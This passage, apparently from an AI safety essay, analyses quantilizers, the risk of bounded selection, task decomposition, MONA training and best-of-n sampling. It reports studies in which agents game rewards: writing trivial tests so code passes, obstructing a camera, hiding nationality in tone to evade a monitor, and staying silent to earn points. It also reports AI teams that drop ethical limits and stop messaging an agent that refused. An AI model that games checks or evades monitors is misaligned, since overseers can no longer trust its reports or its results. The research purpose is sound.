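Suppose also that one proposal in a million would cause a catastrophe that the stated goal doesn't account for. If a catastrophe has a hidden cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, the expected hidden cost is just the probability of catastrophe. Taylor's bound on the quantilizer's risk is then one in a million divided by one in a billion, which is 1,000. Since no probability can exceed 1 anyway, the bound doesn't limit the risk at all.

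The table keeps the catastrophe rate at one in a million and varies how often the base distribution succeeds.

| Base distribution succeeds | Selection needed | Upper bound on the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 3 bits | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 10 bits | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 time in a million | 20 bits | 1 (certainty) |
| 1 time in a billion | 30 bits | 1,000 (uninformative) |

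Each additional bit of selection doubles the bound on the probability of catastrophe. The bound stays below 100% only if unseen catastrophes are rarer than successes under the base distribution, and below 1% only if they are more than a hundred times rarer.

Using a larger q and making more attempts doesn't help. With q at one in 100,000, the bound on the chance of catastrophe falls to 10% per pick, but only one pick in 10,000 succeeds. Someone who carries out each action picked until one works will need about 10,000 of them, so the bound on the expected number of catastrophes is again 1,000. Long sequences of decisions also raise other problems. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends the method to such sequences by assuming that the costs are independent.

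The bound also weakens MIRI's argument that a quantilizer, unlike a satisficer, will avoid building a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under its base distribution. The argument holds when q is 0.1. But if one human proposal in a million involves writing a program that maximizes the score, and those proposals score highest, a quantilizer with q at one in a billion will choose one of them every time.

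### What the bound leaves open

A bound of 1,000 describes the worst arrangement of harms consistent with the base distribution's average. The real arrangement may be much better, so the bound doesn't show that the quantilizer is dangerous.

In the example, if the ranking is accurate and q matches the success rate, the quantilizer picks at random among the proposals that work, so its risk is the share of those proposals that are harmful. If harm is unrelated to success, that share is the same as among all proposals, and the risk is still one in a million after 30 bits of selection. If working proposals are a thousand times as likely as others to be harmful, the risk is one in a thousand. Every working proposal could even be harmful, since catastrophic proposals outnumber working ones a thousand to one. But many accidents come from botched work, so proposals that succeed might be safer than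 average.

John Wentworth's conjecture about this share is that most working plans for curing cancer are bad for people. Taylor's theorem neither supports nor refutes it.

The share also depends on how the score treats plans that are already good enough. Suppose honest business plans earn up to a million dollars and fraudulent ones earn more. A moderate q gives a mixture, but a very small q leaves only fraudulent plans. An operator who can't see the hidden cost can't tell at what score the fraudulent plans begin, so she doesn't know when to stop lowering q.

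One possible remedy is to make sure that an easy, safe plan exists. If an AI is supposed to make one paperclip, its designers could give it steel, a way to melt and stretch the steel, and manipulator arms, and cap its score at one paperclip. Many of the top-scoring actions would then be slight variations on the obvious safe plan. This works for paperclips because people already know how to make them, but for a task nobody knows how to do, the designers would have to guess whether a safe plan is within reach.

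### When quantilizing is worthwhile

Quantilizing is worthwhile only if four conditions hold. The first is that a modest improvement on the human demonstrator is enough, since the limit on harm grows with 1/q. A hard task violates this condition if the demonstrator almost never succeeds at it.

The guarantee also requires people to have conveyed everything important through either the stated goal or their own behavior. Carey reasons that a good teacher may leave some requirements out of the instructions but should then demonstrate them properly. And the system must not make rare, enormous hidden benefits less likely, because the proof does not account for them.

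Finally, the score has to rise steeply enough to outweigh the extra risk. If the base distribution has an average hidden cost of $1, a 0.1-quantilizer's could be as high as $10, so it must gain more than $9 in score before its guaranteed result is better than that of plain imitation. For a task that either succeeds or fails, the value of success times its probability under the base distribution has to exceed the damage of a catastrophe times its probability. If a catastrophe would do a thousand times as much damage as success is worth, success must be more than a thousand times as likely as the catastrophe.

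Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which an agent could score well without doing what was intended. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but was scored on leaning forward. In another, a car in a valley was supposed to reach a finish line but scored points for being far to the right. The third was a pinball game in which a player could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, an agent trained to maximize the score scored high but did badly on the intended task.

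The quantilizers did better on the real tasks than the maximizers, but only the robot's 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat an agent that copied the human demonstrations. In the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where Taylor's guarantee applied, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the copying agent. These experiments are small, and they show how far such methods are from a one-in-a-billion task. Carey had 3,835 recorded attempts at the robot task, so the top hundredth contained about 38 examples to learn from, and the top billionth would have contained none.

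### Sampling from a language model

The LessWrong wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) explains a natural way to approximate one. A developer trains a language model on human writing, prompts it to describe how a good person would accomplish a task, samples many answers and keeps the one that scores highest. The best of 1,000 answers falls roughly in the top thousandth of the answers the model would produce.

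Jermyn concludes that this gains little, because the system becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. A single answer is about as safe as a random good person's, but also about as unlikely to solve a problem in quantum chemistry. With many samples, the winning answer might come from the model imitating a brilliant biologist at her best, or imitating a deceptive AI that is pretending to be that biologist. Both are rare under the base distribution, and a strict filter can select either.

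Sampling is also expensive. Each additional bit of selection doubles the number of answers a developer must draw, so 30 bits require about a billion answers. Jermyn suspects the developer would do better to spend the money on a bigger model.

One commenter replied that quantilizers were never meant to make language models safer, but to offer an alternative to riskier kinds of AI when the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter was more worried that the training data might be unsafe to begin with, and thought that training a second model on the filtered answers might avoid the downside of filtering. Another commenter pointed out that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden harm can be unlimited. The guarantee actually requires only that the average hidden harm under the base distribution be finite, but when a single action could be ruinous, that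 average depends on events too rare for anyone to have observed.

Jermyn's argument is convincing if the base distribution stays fixed, but a developer can change that distribution, for example by asking the model to write as an extremely capable person. Jermyn warns that such a person is also more capable of doing harm, perhaps by inventing a useful technology that happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. The change improves the guarantee only if it increases the probability of success by a larger factor than the probability of catastrophe.

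### An optimizer that can send only a few bits

One critic sees the quantilizer as a version of an older idea, letting a powerful AI produce only a very short output. The argument goes in two directions and assumes that the base distribution consists of random strings of symbols, each describing a strategy.

- A strategy that takes n bits to write down makes up about one in 2ⁿ of all random strategies. So a quantilizer with q near 1/2ⁿ does at least as well as the best strategy of that length.
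- In a long numbered list of random strategies, the first to fall in the top 1/2ⁿ will probably appear somewhere around position 2ⁿ. Writing down its position takes about n bits. So a perfect optimizer limited to about n bits can name that strategy and do as well as the quantilizer.

A quantilizer that applies 30 bits of selection is therefore as powerful, up to a small constant, as a perfect optimizer that can output only 30 bits, about as much information as a six-letter word. Taylor's colleagues at MIRI had already judged that limiting an AI's input and output was an unsatisfactory way to control it, so the critic concluded that quantilizers fail too.

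This conclusion depends heavily on the choice of random strategies as the base distribution. A humanoid robot given random motor commands will almost always just twitch on the floor, so getting a cup of coffee would require an extremely small q. If people instead steer the robot with a joystick and manage to make coffee about half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer based on their attempts would do better than they do. This quantilizer is equivalent to an imitator of those people plus a superintelligence that can send the imitator only 2 bits, which select one of four human-like attempts.

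The equivalence shows that nearly all of a quantilizer's safety comes from the base distribution, but it doesn't refute quantilizers. A superintelligence that can send 30 bits can choose among about a billion human-like plans, and how dangerous that is depends on what the rarest of those plans contain. The equivalence also covers only the output, so it leaves out any effect a very intelligent scoring system might have on the world through its hardware.

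### Imitators that can't rule things out

In the example, one human proposal in a million was catastrophic. But a real system would draw its proposals from a learned imitation of people, which may give too much probability to things people would never do.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine this problem for a relative of quantilizing that is common in training language models. The developer rewards a model for high scores but penalizes it for straying from an imitator of human text. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence an observer would gather on average that the actions came from the trained model rather than the imitator. A one-in-a-billion quantilizer has a KL divergence of at most 30 bits from its base distribution. The KL penalty limits only an average, whereas a quantilizer limits how much the probability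 of any single action can rise.

An agent that stays close to the imitator can still be far from the human. Suppose the human would never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand because the imitator has never seen the situation. An agent that takes the action one time in a thousand matches the imitator exactly, but its KL divergence from the human is infinite because the human never takes that action.

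The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that could explain the human's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the data so far, there is another that behaves identically until some event first happens, and from then on maximizes the score. If the event and the scoring rule are simple to describe, this second program is only slightly longer, so the imitator gives it only somewhat less weight. The data can't count against it, because the event has never happened. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to scoring nearly the maximum, and its KL divergence from the imitator will be roughly the number of bits needed to describe the switch.

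More data hardly helps. As the imitator sees more human behavior, the simplest event it hasn't yet seen becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral played the student and served as the imitator. The agent had a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) for the whole conversation, so the larger budget is close to the selection needed for the one-in-a-billion task.

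With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. It used much of the budget on its first empty messages, which established a pattern of silence that it could continue using almost none of the remainder. The student then fell silent too, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half a point. The agent even switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it managed to stay silent only part of the time. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat agent in about 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in about 85%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence.

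The experiment produced only a rude teacher, which is far from a catastrophe, and it doesn't confirm the whole theory. The ideal imitator is impossible to build, Mixtral only loosely resembles it, and the agent's behavior was not simple for the reason the theorem gives. But the experiment shows that about 29 bits can be enough to turn a decent imitator into an agent whose behavior few people would imitate. It also suggests that the budget for the whole conversation matters more than the budget per word, since the agent was silent at least as often when the same total was spread over a longer conversation.

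Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the human's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human for help. If the true explanation is in the set, which is very likely with the right settings, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human would. An agent that stays close to the imitator then also stays close to the human. The requests for help become rarer over time.

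Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this imitator. Even a perfect one would lower the catastrophe rate only to the human level and would not make success more common. If people solve a task once in a billion tries and cause a catastrophe once in a million, the bound is still 1,000. The system would probably also ask for help most often in unfamiliar situations, where the solutions to hard problems are likely to be.

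### What theorems can settle

Taylor's theorems show how much safety a designer can guarantee from the base distribution's average harm alone. If a task has a success rate of one in a billion, the designer can guarantee almost nothing unless she knows that catastrophes are even rarer.

She can't easily learn this by testing. To be 95% confident that something happens less than once in a billion draws, she needs about three billion draws in which it never happens. By then she should have found about three solutions and would no longer need the quantilizer. She might also overlook some of the catastrophes, since hidden costs are by definition missing from the score.

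Knowledge that a solution is safe has to come from something other than the quantilizer's guarantee. It can come from limits on the kind of output, as in Donald Hobson's search over arrangements of 100 atoms, where no option is complicated enough to be dangerous. Developers can also make success more common. If a better model solves the task once in ten tries, a quantilizer needs only about 3 bits of selection. However, the training that improved the model was also a form of optimization and may have changed how often the model does harm. Researchers can measure how often language models solve hard problems, but they can't use a theorem to determine what share of the working solutions is harmful, because that depends on the task and on the model that proposes them.

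## Whether many weakly optimizing steps add up to a strong optimizer

Keeping the best of a billion answers is a crude way to get 30 bits of selection. People do most difficult work in stages, and a machine can too, selecting a little at each stage. Suppose a language model writes a plan in 100 steps. At each step it proposes eight continuations, and a scoring program keeps the best. Each choice adds 3 bits of selection, so the whole plan gets 300 bits from only 800 samples. Getting 300 bits from a single choice would take about 8¹⁰⁰ samples, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

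The quantilizer's bound on harm is useless for a single pick of that size, but for 100 small picks the bound depends on whether the harm comes from individual steps or from how the steps combine.

### Harm in a step and harm in a combination

Suppose that each harm comes from one identifiable step, such as a command that deletes a database. Suppose also that without selection, one step would do an expected hidden harm of at most c, whatever had happened before it. A continuation can win only if it appears among the eight samples, and the chance of that is at most eight times its chance in one sample. So selection raises the expected harm of a step to at most 8c, and the harm of the whole plan to at most

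100 × 8 × c = 800c

If c is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the plan's risk is at most 1 in 1,250, despite its 300 bits of selection.

The bound is much weaker if every step is harmless and only the combination does damage. Each pick can multiply a continuation's probability by up to 8, so 100 picks can multiply a particular sequence's probability by up to 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. An exact quantilizer that picks from the top eighth at each step can reach this limit. For example, a harmful plan might need one particular ordinary choice at every step, each of which the model would make one time in eight. The model would practically never write this plan without selection, but the quantilizer always writes it if each of those choices scores highest at its step. Even a harm that depends on just ten steps can become about a billion (8¹⁰) times as likely.

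This worst case requires the scores at different steps to favor parts of the same harmful combination, which can happen without any planning. Suppose a hospital's software makes 100 staffing decisions and picks the cheapest of eight proposals each time. Each cut may be safe by itself, but together they could leave nobody on the night shift who can treat sepsis. The scores favor this combination because they all leave out the effect on patient care. Scores can also come to favor a harmful combination if some process rates the steps by the final result and learns which combinations rate well. Without a shared omission or this kind of learning, the selection has little to do with the harm, and the risk should stay near what it was without selection.

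The smaller bound also holds only if c applies to each step "whatever had happened before it". Early choices can lead into unfamiliar situations where the model's next step is much riskier than usual. A designer who measured c only in ordinary situations would then have the wrong value.

### The case for splitting work up

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) makes the fullest case for building AI out of limited parts. He argues that people can get everything they want from very advanced AI through a growing collection of services, each of which performs a task, such as translating languages or developing new services. Some services might be superhuman, and together they could cover any task people want done, but no single agent with its own long-term goal would have to run them.

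Drexler also denies that stronger optimization always means more danger. Optimizing a car for racing makes it worse at carrying passengers. Similarly, hard optimization for a narrow task should strip an AI system of abilities the task doesn't need, since those abilities use computing power. This works if the task is limited in space, time and scope, and if the score penalizes resource use and unwanted side effects. Distant consequences then add nothing to the score, so the system isn't optimized to pursue them. Developers can also limit the information each component receives, since a component can't pass on information it never had, however it encodes its messages.

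Drexler gives reasons to expect a small c in the calculation and little coordination between steps. His weakest assumption is that the score will penalize side effects, since it misses hidden ones. He suggests training separate models to predict what people would disapprove of, which would help with the harms those models recognize. He doesn't claim that a system of services is inherently safe, and he lists the conditions for avoiding "emergent agent-like behaviors" as a subject for further study.

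Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed building a powerful system out of small pieces of human-like thinking. His scheme, iterated distillation and amplification, starts with a person, or an AI trained to imitate one, working for a short time. In the amplification step, several copies work together on a harder problem. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to imitate the whole group. They then repeat the process with copies of the new model. A commenter on Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay* explained that the pieces are short because it is much easier to collect examples of what a person does in ten minutes than in ten years.

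The scheme can compete with other kinds of AI only if hard thinking divides into such pieces. Researchers call this the factored cognition hypothesis. It holds that people can solve complex problems by repeatedly splitting them into self-contained parts, which someone can solve without knowing the larger problem. For example, a person might do one calculation for a physics problem without knowing that it involves physics.

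Another commenter compared the hoped-for safety to that of a bureaucracy in which everyone just does their job, and an observer could understand all of it by following the official paperwork. But the commenter said training doesn't produce such workers by default, because it also rewards them for telling the boss what the boss wants to hear.

### Early trials with people

Ought, a research organization, tested factored cognition on people before language models were good enough to take part. Goldhaber and Evans describe its relay experiment, which ran from September to November 2018. In it, 103 programmers worked on mathematical programming puzzles for ten minutes each. Each player received the notes and code of the previous players and passed them on to the next.

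The players worked for 48 hours in total, starting 40 problems and solving four. They spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, and Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. The longest chain had 41 players and probably failed because of a one-line bug, which nobody could find in ten minutes. One participant recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. At other times the participant opened a ten-page document and spent the whole turn reading it.

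The players were inexperienced and spread thinly over the problems, and nobody properly compared them with people working alone. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how far decomposition can go, but it does show two ways decomposition fails. Passing on context takes time, and an error can survive many workers if finding it requires understanding the whole.

Ought (2020) then tried splitting up the checking of an argument instead of the problem-solving. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it, supported by subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to rebut the claim. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges rejected any step, the whole claim counted as rejected.

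The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With the most detailed arguments, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly. It accepted only one of the false claims, but also only 10 of the true ones. Ought saw the data before choosing the cutoffs for accepting a step, and other reasonable cutoffs gave 59% or 55% accuracy. Ought called the method brittle.

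The mistakes are more informative than the totals. In one, judges accepted the false claim that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. Four subclaims seemed to support the claim by showing that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic approach to history. Judges overlooked this difference, and the rebuttal couldn't include an explanation because it had to consist of quotations. In other cases, a quotation supported a claim only when read without the rest of the review.

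### A million steps without an error

By 2025, researchers could give each small step to a language model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Leading language models working alone had failed with more than about six disks.

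A separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, handled each move. The model received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and it returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each call until one answer had appeared three more times than any other. It also threw out any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, since these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

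If a model gives the right answer with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with it, then the chance that the right one gets k votes ahead first is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

With a typical error rate of one in a thousand, a lead of three votes reduces it to about one in a billion. If errors are independent, a run of a million steps should succeed about 99.9% of the time. The errors weren't quite independent, since a few steps were unusually hard for the model and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system still made every move correctly.

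This result shows that the total number of bits is a poor measure of danger. If the model was right 999 times in 1,000, making each move certain took about 0.0014 bits, or about 1,500 bits over the whole run. That is five times the total for the 100-step plan, even though the model only moved disks between pegs.

Voting also differs from picking the best of eight because it favors the answer the model gives most often. This makes rare answers rarer, including harmful ones, but it also means voting can't find a solution that the model seldom proposes. If most samples share a mistake or overlook the same harm, voting won't correct it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that decomposition can make long work reliable, but it provides little evidence on whether decomposition can find the unusual ideas that hard problems need.

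Meyerson and colleagues similarly distinguish insight, which produces plans, from execution, which carries them out, and they tested only execution. They argue that tiny steps also make AI safer because developers can audit and isolate an agent that sees only one step, separate agents have less chance to collude, and small models can do most of the work. These advantages seem real when the harm is in a single step, but an agent that sees only one step would have trouble noticing harm that comes from the combination of steps.

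### Training an AI one step at a time

A system trained on final results can learn to use early steps to set up later ones in ways that raise its score and that no human overseer understands. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a way to prevent this, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (*MONA*).

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the sum of all later rewards. MONA adjusts each action using only the reward for that action, which has two parts:

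reward for a step = immediate result + overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later

The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways the overseer thinks are useful. Training gives it no incentive to set up a trick that succeeds three steps later.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, many with the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned a lower reward but did better on the good tests.

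In another experiment, an agent rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A separate model penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained agent learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favorably for a Welsh teacher and doubtfully for an English one. The agent trained with MONA didn't learn this, and it scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

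In the third test, a simple grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera then ended the game. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to obstruct the camera with one block so they could score with both. The myopic agent pushed one block in, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did so without cheating.

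MONA's drawback is that it gives up strategies the overseer can't appreciate in advance. The researchers' example is "Move 37", which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it beforehand, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues think such agents could still become superhuman, since judging a good step is easier than thinking of it. But they did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, which they thought had limited potential for harm.

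The protection also fails if the overseer's estimate depends on what actually happens. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each rewritten application by running it through a fixed copy of the decision-maker. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone. This fits the calculation, because feedback from final results is one of the two things that can make the steps work toward the same goal. MONA also doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step, so developers have to keep each step small enough to judge. The evidence comes from two-step tasks and a toy world, which differ greatly from a hundred-step task in a real company.

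### When the scaffold is the agent

MONA changes how developers train a model, but they can also add selection after training, through the program that runs the model, called a scaffold. The scaffold prompts the model for one step after another and carries the steps out, so the loop can optimize for a target even if the model has no goals of its own.

Suppose a scaffold simulates the 100-step plan 1,000 times and keeps the run with the best final result. This adds only 10 bits of selection, but it selects among whole combinations of steps and can make a harmful combination up to 1,000 times as likely. A scaffold that also gives the model a record of which attempts worked adds more, because each attempt then builds on the last. A scaffold that runs the plan once and never compares final results adds no selection of this kind.

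A system that stops at every unexpected obstacle needs constant help, so developers have a reason to let it handle more of them itself. If they keep doing this, they may end up with a powerful optimizer even though no neural network in it has a goal of its own. But they can stop short of that. The scaffold's target is usually written in code or plain text, so people can read and change it. Developers can also limit the number of attempts or require a person to approve certain steps. These controls are much harder to apply to a goal inside a network.

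A weak part can also call a stronger one, whose optimization Arbital would count as well. In a decomposed system, this may take just one ordinary step, and models that use software tools make such calls all the time. Choosing to run a search program might use 3 bits, and the program might then examine a trillion options, which adds another 40 bits. The total of 300 bits would leave out those 40. The bound of 800c would still hold, but only if c included whatever the program might do.

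### Teams that behave worse than their members

In 2026, several groups measured whether a team of AI agents behaves as well as one agent built from the same model. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set up a consulting firm and a software team, mostly using Anthropic's Claude models. The consultants had ten assignments based on real cases in which US agencies had punished companies. One was to raise a regional bank's profits, which Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory lending. The software team had to build a news recommender, where false stories drew more views, and a hospital policy, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

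The teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics, which the researchers defined as following Anthropic's published rules for Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, the difference in ethics was 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the difference was because single agents refused more assignments, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score. Among proposals that did the assignment, the difference was still 2.27 points. On a task about selling painkillers, single agents averaged 5.16 and teams 3.42.

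Shen and colleagues traced the difference partly to decomposition. Agents that worked on a narrow part of the problem dropped ethical limits that applied to the whole problem. Others failed to correct another agent's bad proposal. When an agent refused to take part, the rest stopped emailing it and carried on, so the final report was less likely to contain a refusal. Adding reviewers alone did not eliminate the difference.

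The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, and they don't claim that every model shows the same gap. Another model did most of the grading, although human raters who scored 74 of the proposals also found the difference. The teams exchanged many messages before writing anything, so some of the gap may come from more searching rather than from splitting up the work. Still, the teams did better on the stated goal but worse on what it left out, with no sign that any agent was scheming, as one would expect if the harm comes from combining the agents' work.

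*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar failure in six leading models when one model splits up a task and hands the parts to others. This happened without anyone attacking the system, and some of the resulting harm took the form of malicious commands to software tools, which would have had real effects outside the test environment. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work on deliberate misuse, in which an adversary got harmful results from safe models by giving them innocent-looking pieces of a task.

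These failures may be fairly easy to reduce. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) attributes much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, since agents that respect each other's roles can all leave the safety of the whole system to someone else. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead and have a coordinating agent write down system-wide safety requirements. Teams then behaved much like single agents. A safety lead may succeed where ordinary review failed because it knows what the whole system must avoid and has the authority to act on that knowledge. But this gives one agent the broad view that decomposition was supposed to make unnecessary.

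### Who chooses the steps?

A combination lock with 100 dials and eight positions on each has 8¹⁰⁰ settings. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, anyone can open the lock in at most 800 tries. A good decomposition of a task helps in the same way, by supplying intermediate goals that let a scorer recognize a good step before the task is finished. Finding those goals is part of the search, and it makes the rest of the search easier.

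In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, every prompt included the strategy, which mathematicians had long known. In the relay, somebody had to understand much of the problem before they could identify a test for prime numbers as the next step. Proving a new theorem or finding a new kind of drug may be hard mainly because nobody knows what the intermediate goals are.

If a model has to choose all the intermediate goals at once, that choice can have the same problem as the single-pick quantilizer. Suppose one list of goals in a billion would lead to a cure. Finding it in one pick takes 30 bits of optimization, and the small steps that follow don't make that pick safer. The teams in the 2026 experiments had this structure on a small scale, because a manager or coordinating model divided the work. If people choose the goals instead, their foresight limits what the system can do, as it does in MONA.

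The choice of goals might itself break into small steps. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had some agents propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and others solve the smallest pieces. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, a task that people already know good ways to divide. They leave open whether some important problems have no usable decomposition, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

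A person can read a written list of sub-tasks before any work begins, which isn't possible with a plan hidden inside a network. Reading the list helps against harmful combinations only if the person can tell what the sub-tasks would do together. Ought's judges missed the gap in the argument about the banned film even though they had only four subclaims to read.

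## How much selection language models need to solve hard problems

The one-in-a-billion task was an invented example, but researchers can measure real success rates by treating a trained language model as the base distribution. They give it a problem, draw many answers and count how many it takes to get a correct one.

### From samples to bits

If each answer is right with probability p, then k answers are all wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. For a small p, this probability falls to one half when k is about 0.693 ÷ p. So if a model solves a problem once in a million tries, a developer needs about 693,000 answers for an even chance that at least one is right. Picking one answer out of 693,000 takes about 19 bits of selection. Raising the chance to 95% takes about three million answers, but only 2 more bits.

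A related measure is how far this selection moves the output from the base distribution, in KL divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the standard formula for keeping the highest-scoring of n answers, known as best-of-n sampling:

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1) ÷ n nats

If u is the fraction of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer, keeping the best of n multiplies that answer's probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence from the model's original distribution is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For 693,000 answers, this is about 12.4 nats, or 18 bits. The factor is never more than n, so best-of-n sampling, like a quantilizer with q = 1/n, makes no answer more than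 n times as likely as it was under the original distribution.

The formula is exact only if answers never tie. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the true divergence levels off. A pass/fail test produces many ties. If one answer in a million passes, a developer who draws ten million answers almost always gets a random passing answer, and drawing a billion barely changes the result. The true divergence levels off at about 20 bits, while the formula gives 28 for a billion answers. A graded score has no such limit, because there may always be an answer that scores higher.

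### How many problems repeated sampling solves

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from several open models. They measured coverage (also called pass@k), the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right.

| Model and task | Coverage with one answer | Coverage with many answers | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, fixing real software bugs | 15.9% | 56% with 250 | 8 bits |
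| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 | 13 bits |
| Pythia-160M, competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 | 13 bits |

On the software task, 8 bits of selection were enough for a fairly weak model to beat the best single-attempt system of the time, which solved 43%. Pythia's result probably includes many lucky guesses, since the answers to these mathematics problems are often short numbers. Guessing helps much less with programming problems, and no Pythia model solved any of those in 10,000 tries.

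The chance of failing on any one problem shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but the average success rate across a benchmark improves much more slowly. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the negative logarithm of that average falls as a power of the number of attempts. This can happen only if the benchmark contains many problems that a single attempt is very unlikely to solve. The number of bits of selection needed therefore varies among hard problems, and each additional bit makes a few more of them solvable.

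Brown and colleagues also found that models from the same family have similarly shaped coverage curves on a logarithmic scale, but shifted sideways. A better model therefore needs fewer answers, by a roughly constant factor, to reach the same coverage, which reduces the selection required by a roughly fixed number of bits.

Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is right, is useful only if something can pick out the right answer. Unit tests can do this for programs, and proof checkers for formal mathematics. For ordinary mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues tried majority voting and reward models (models trained to score answers). Increasing the number of answers per problem from 100 to 10,000 raised one Llama model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share of problems it got right with the better of these selection methods rose only from 40.5% to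 41.4%. The additional 6.6 bits of search found many right answers that these methods mostly failed to select.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers can also apply selection during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers problems that a program can grade, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that pass. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to give answers it could already produce.

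They compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one answer per problem, but with tens or hundreds, the original "base" models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. Results for programming and visual problems were similar. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each gave 128 answers per problem. In another run, training raised single-answer success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 tries.

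Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers read some of the reasoning. They checked 25 grade-school problems that the base model had solved in fewer than 5% of tries, and for 24 of them, at least one try contained sound reasoning. They also found that distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, did increase the range of problems the model could solve.

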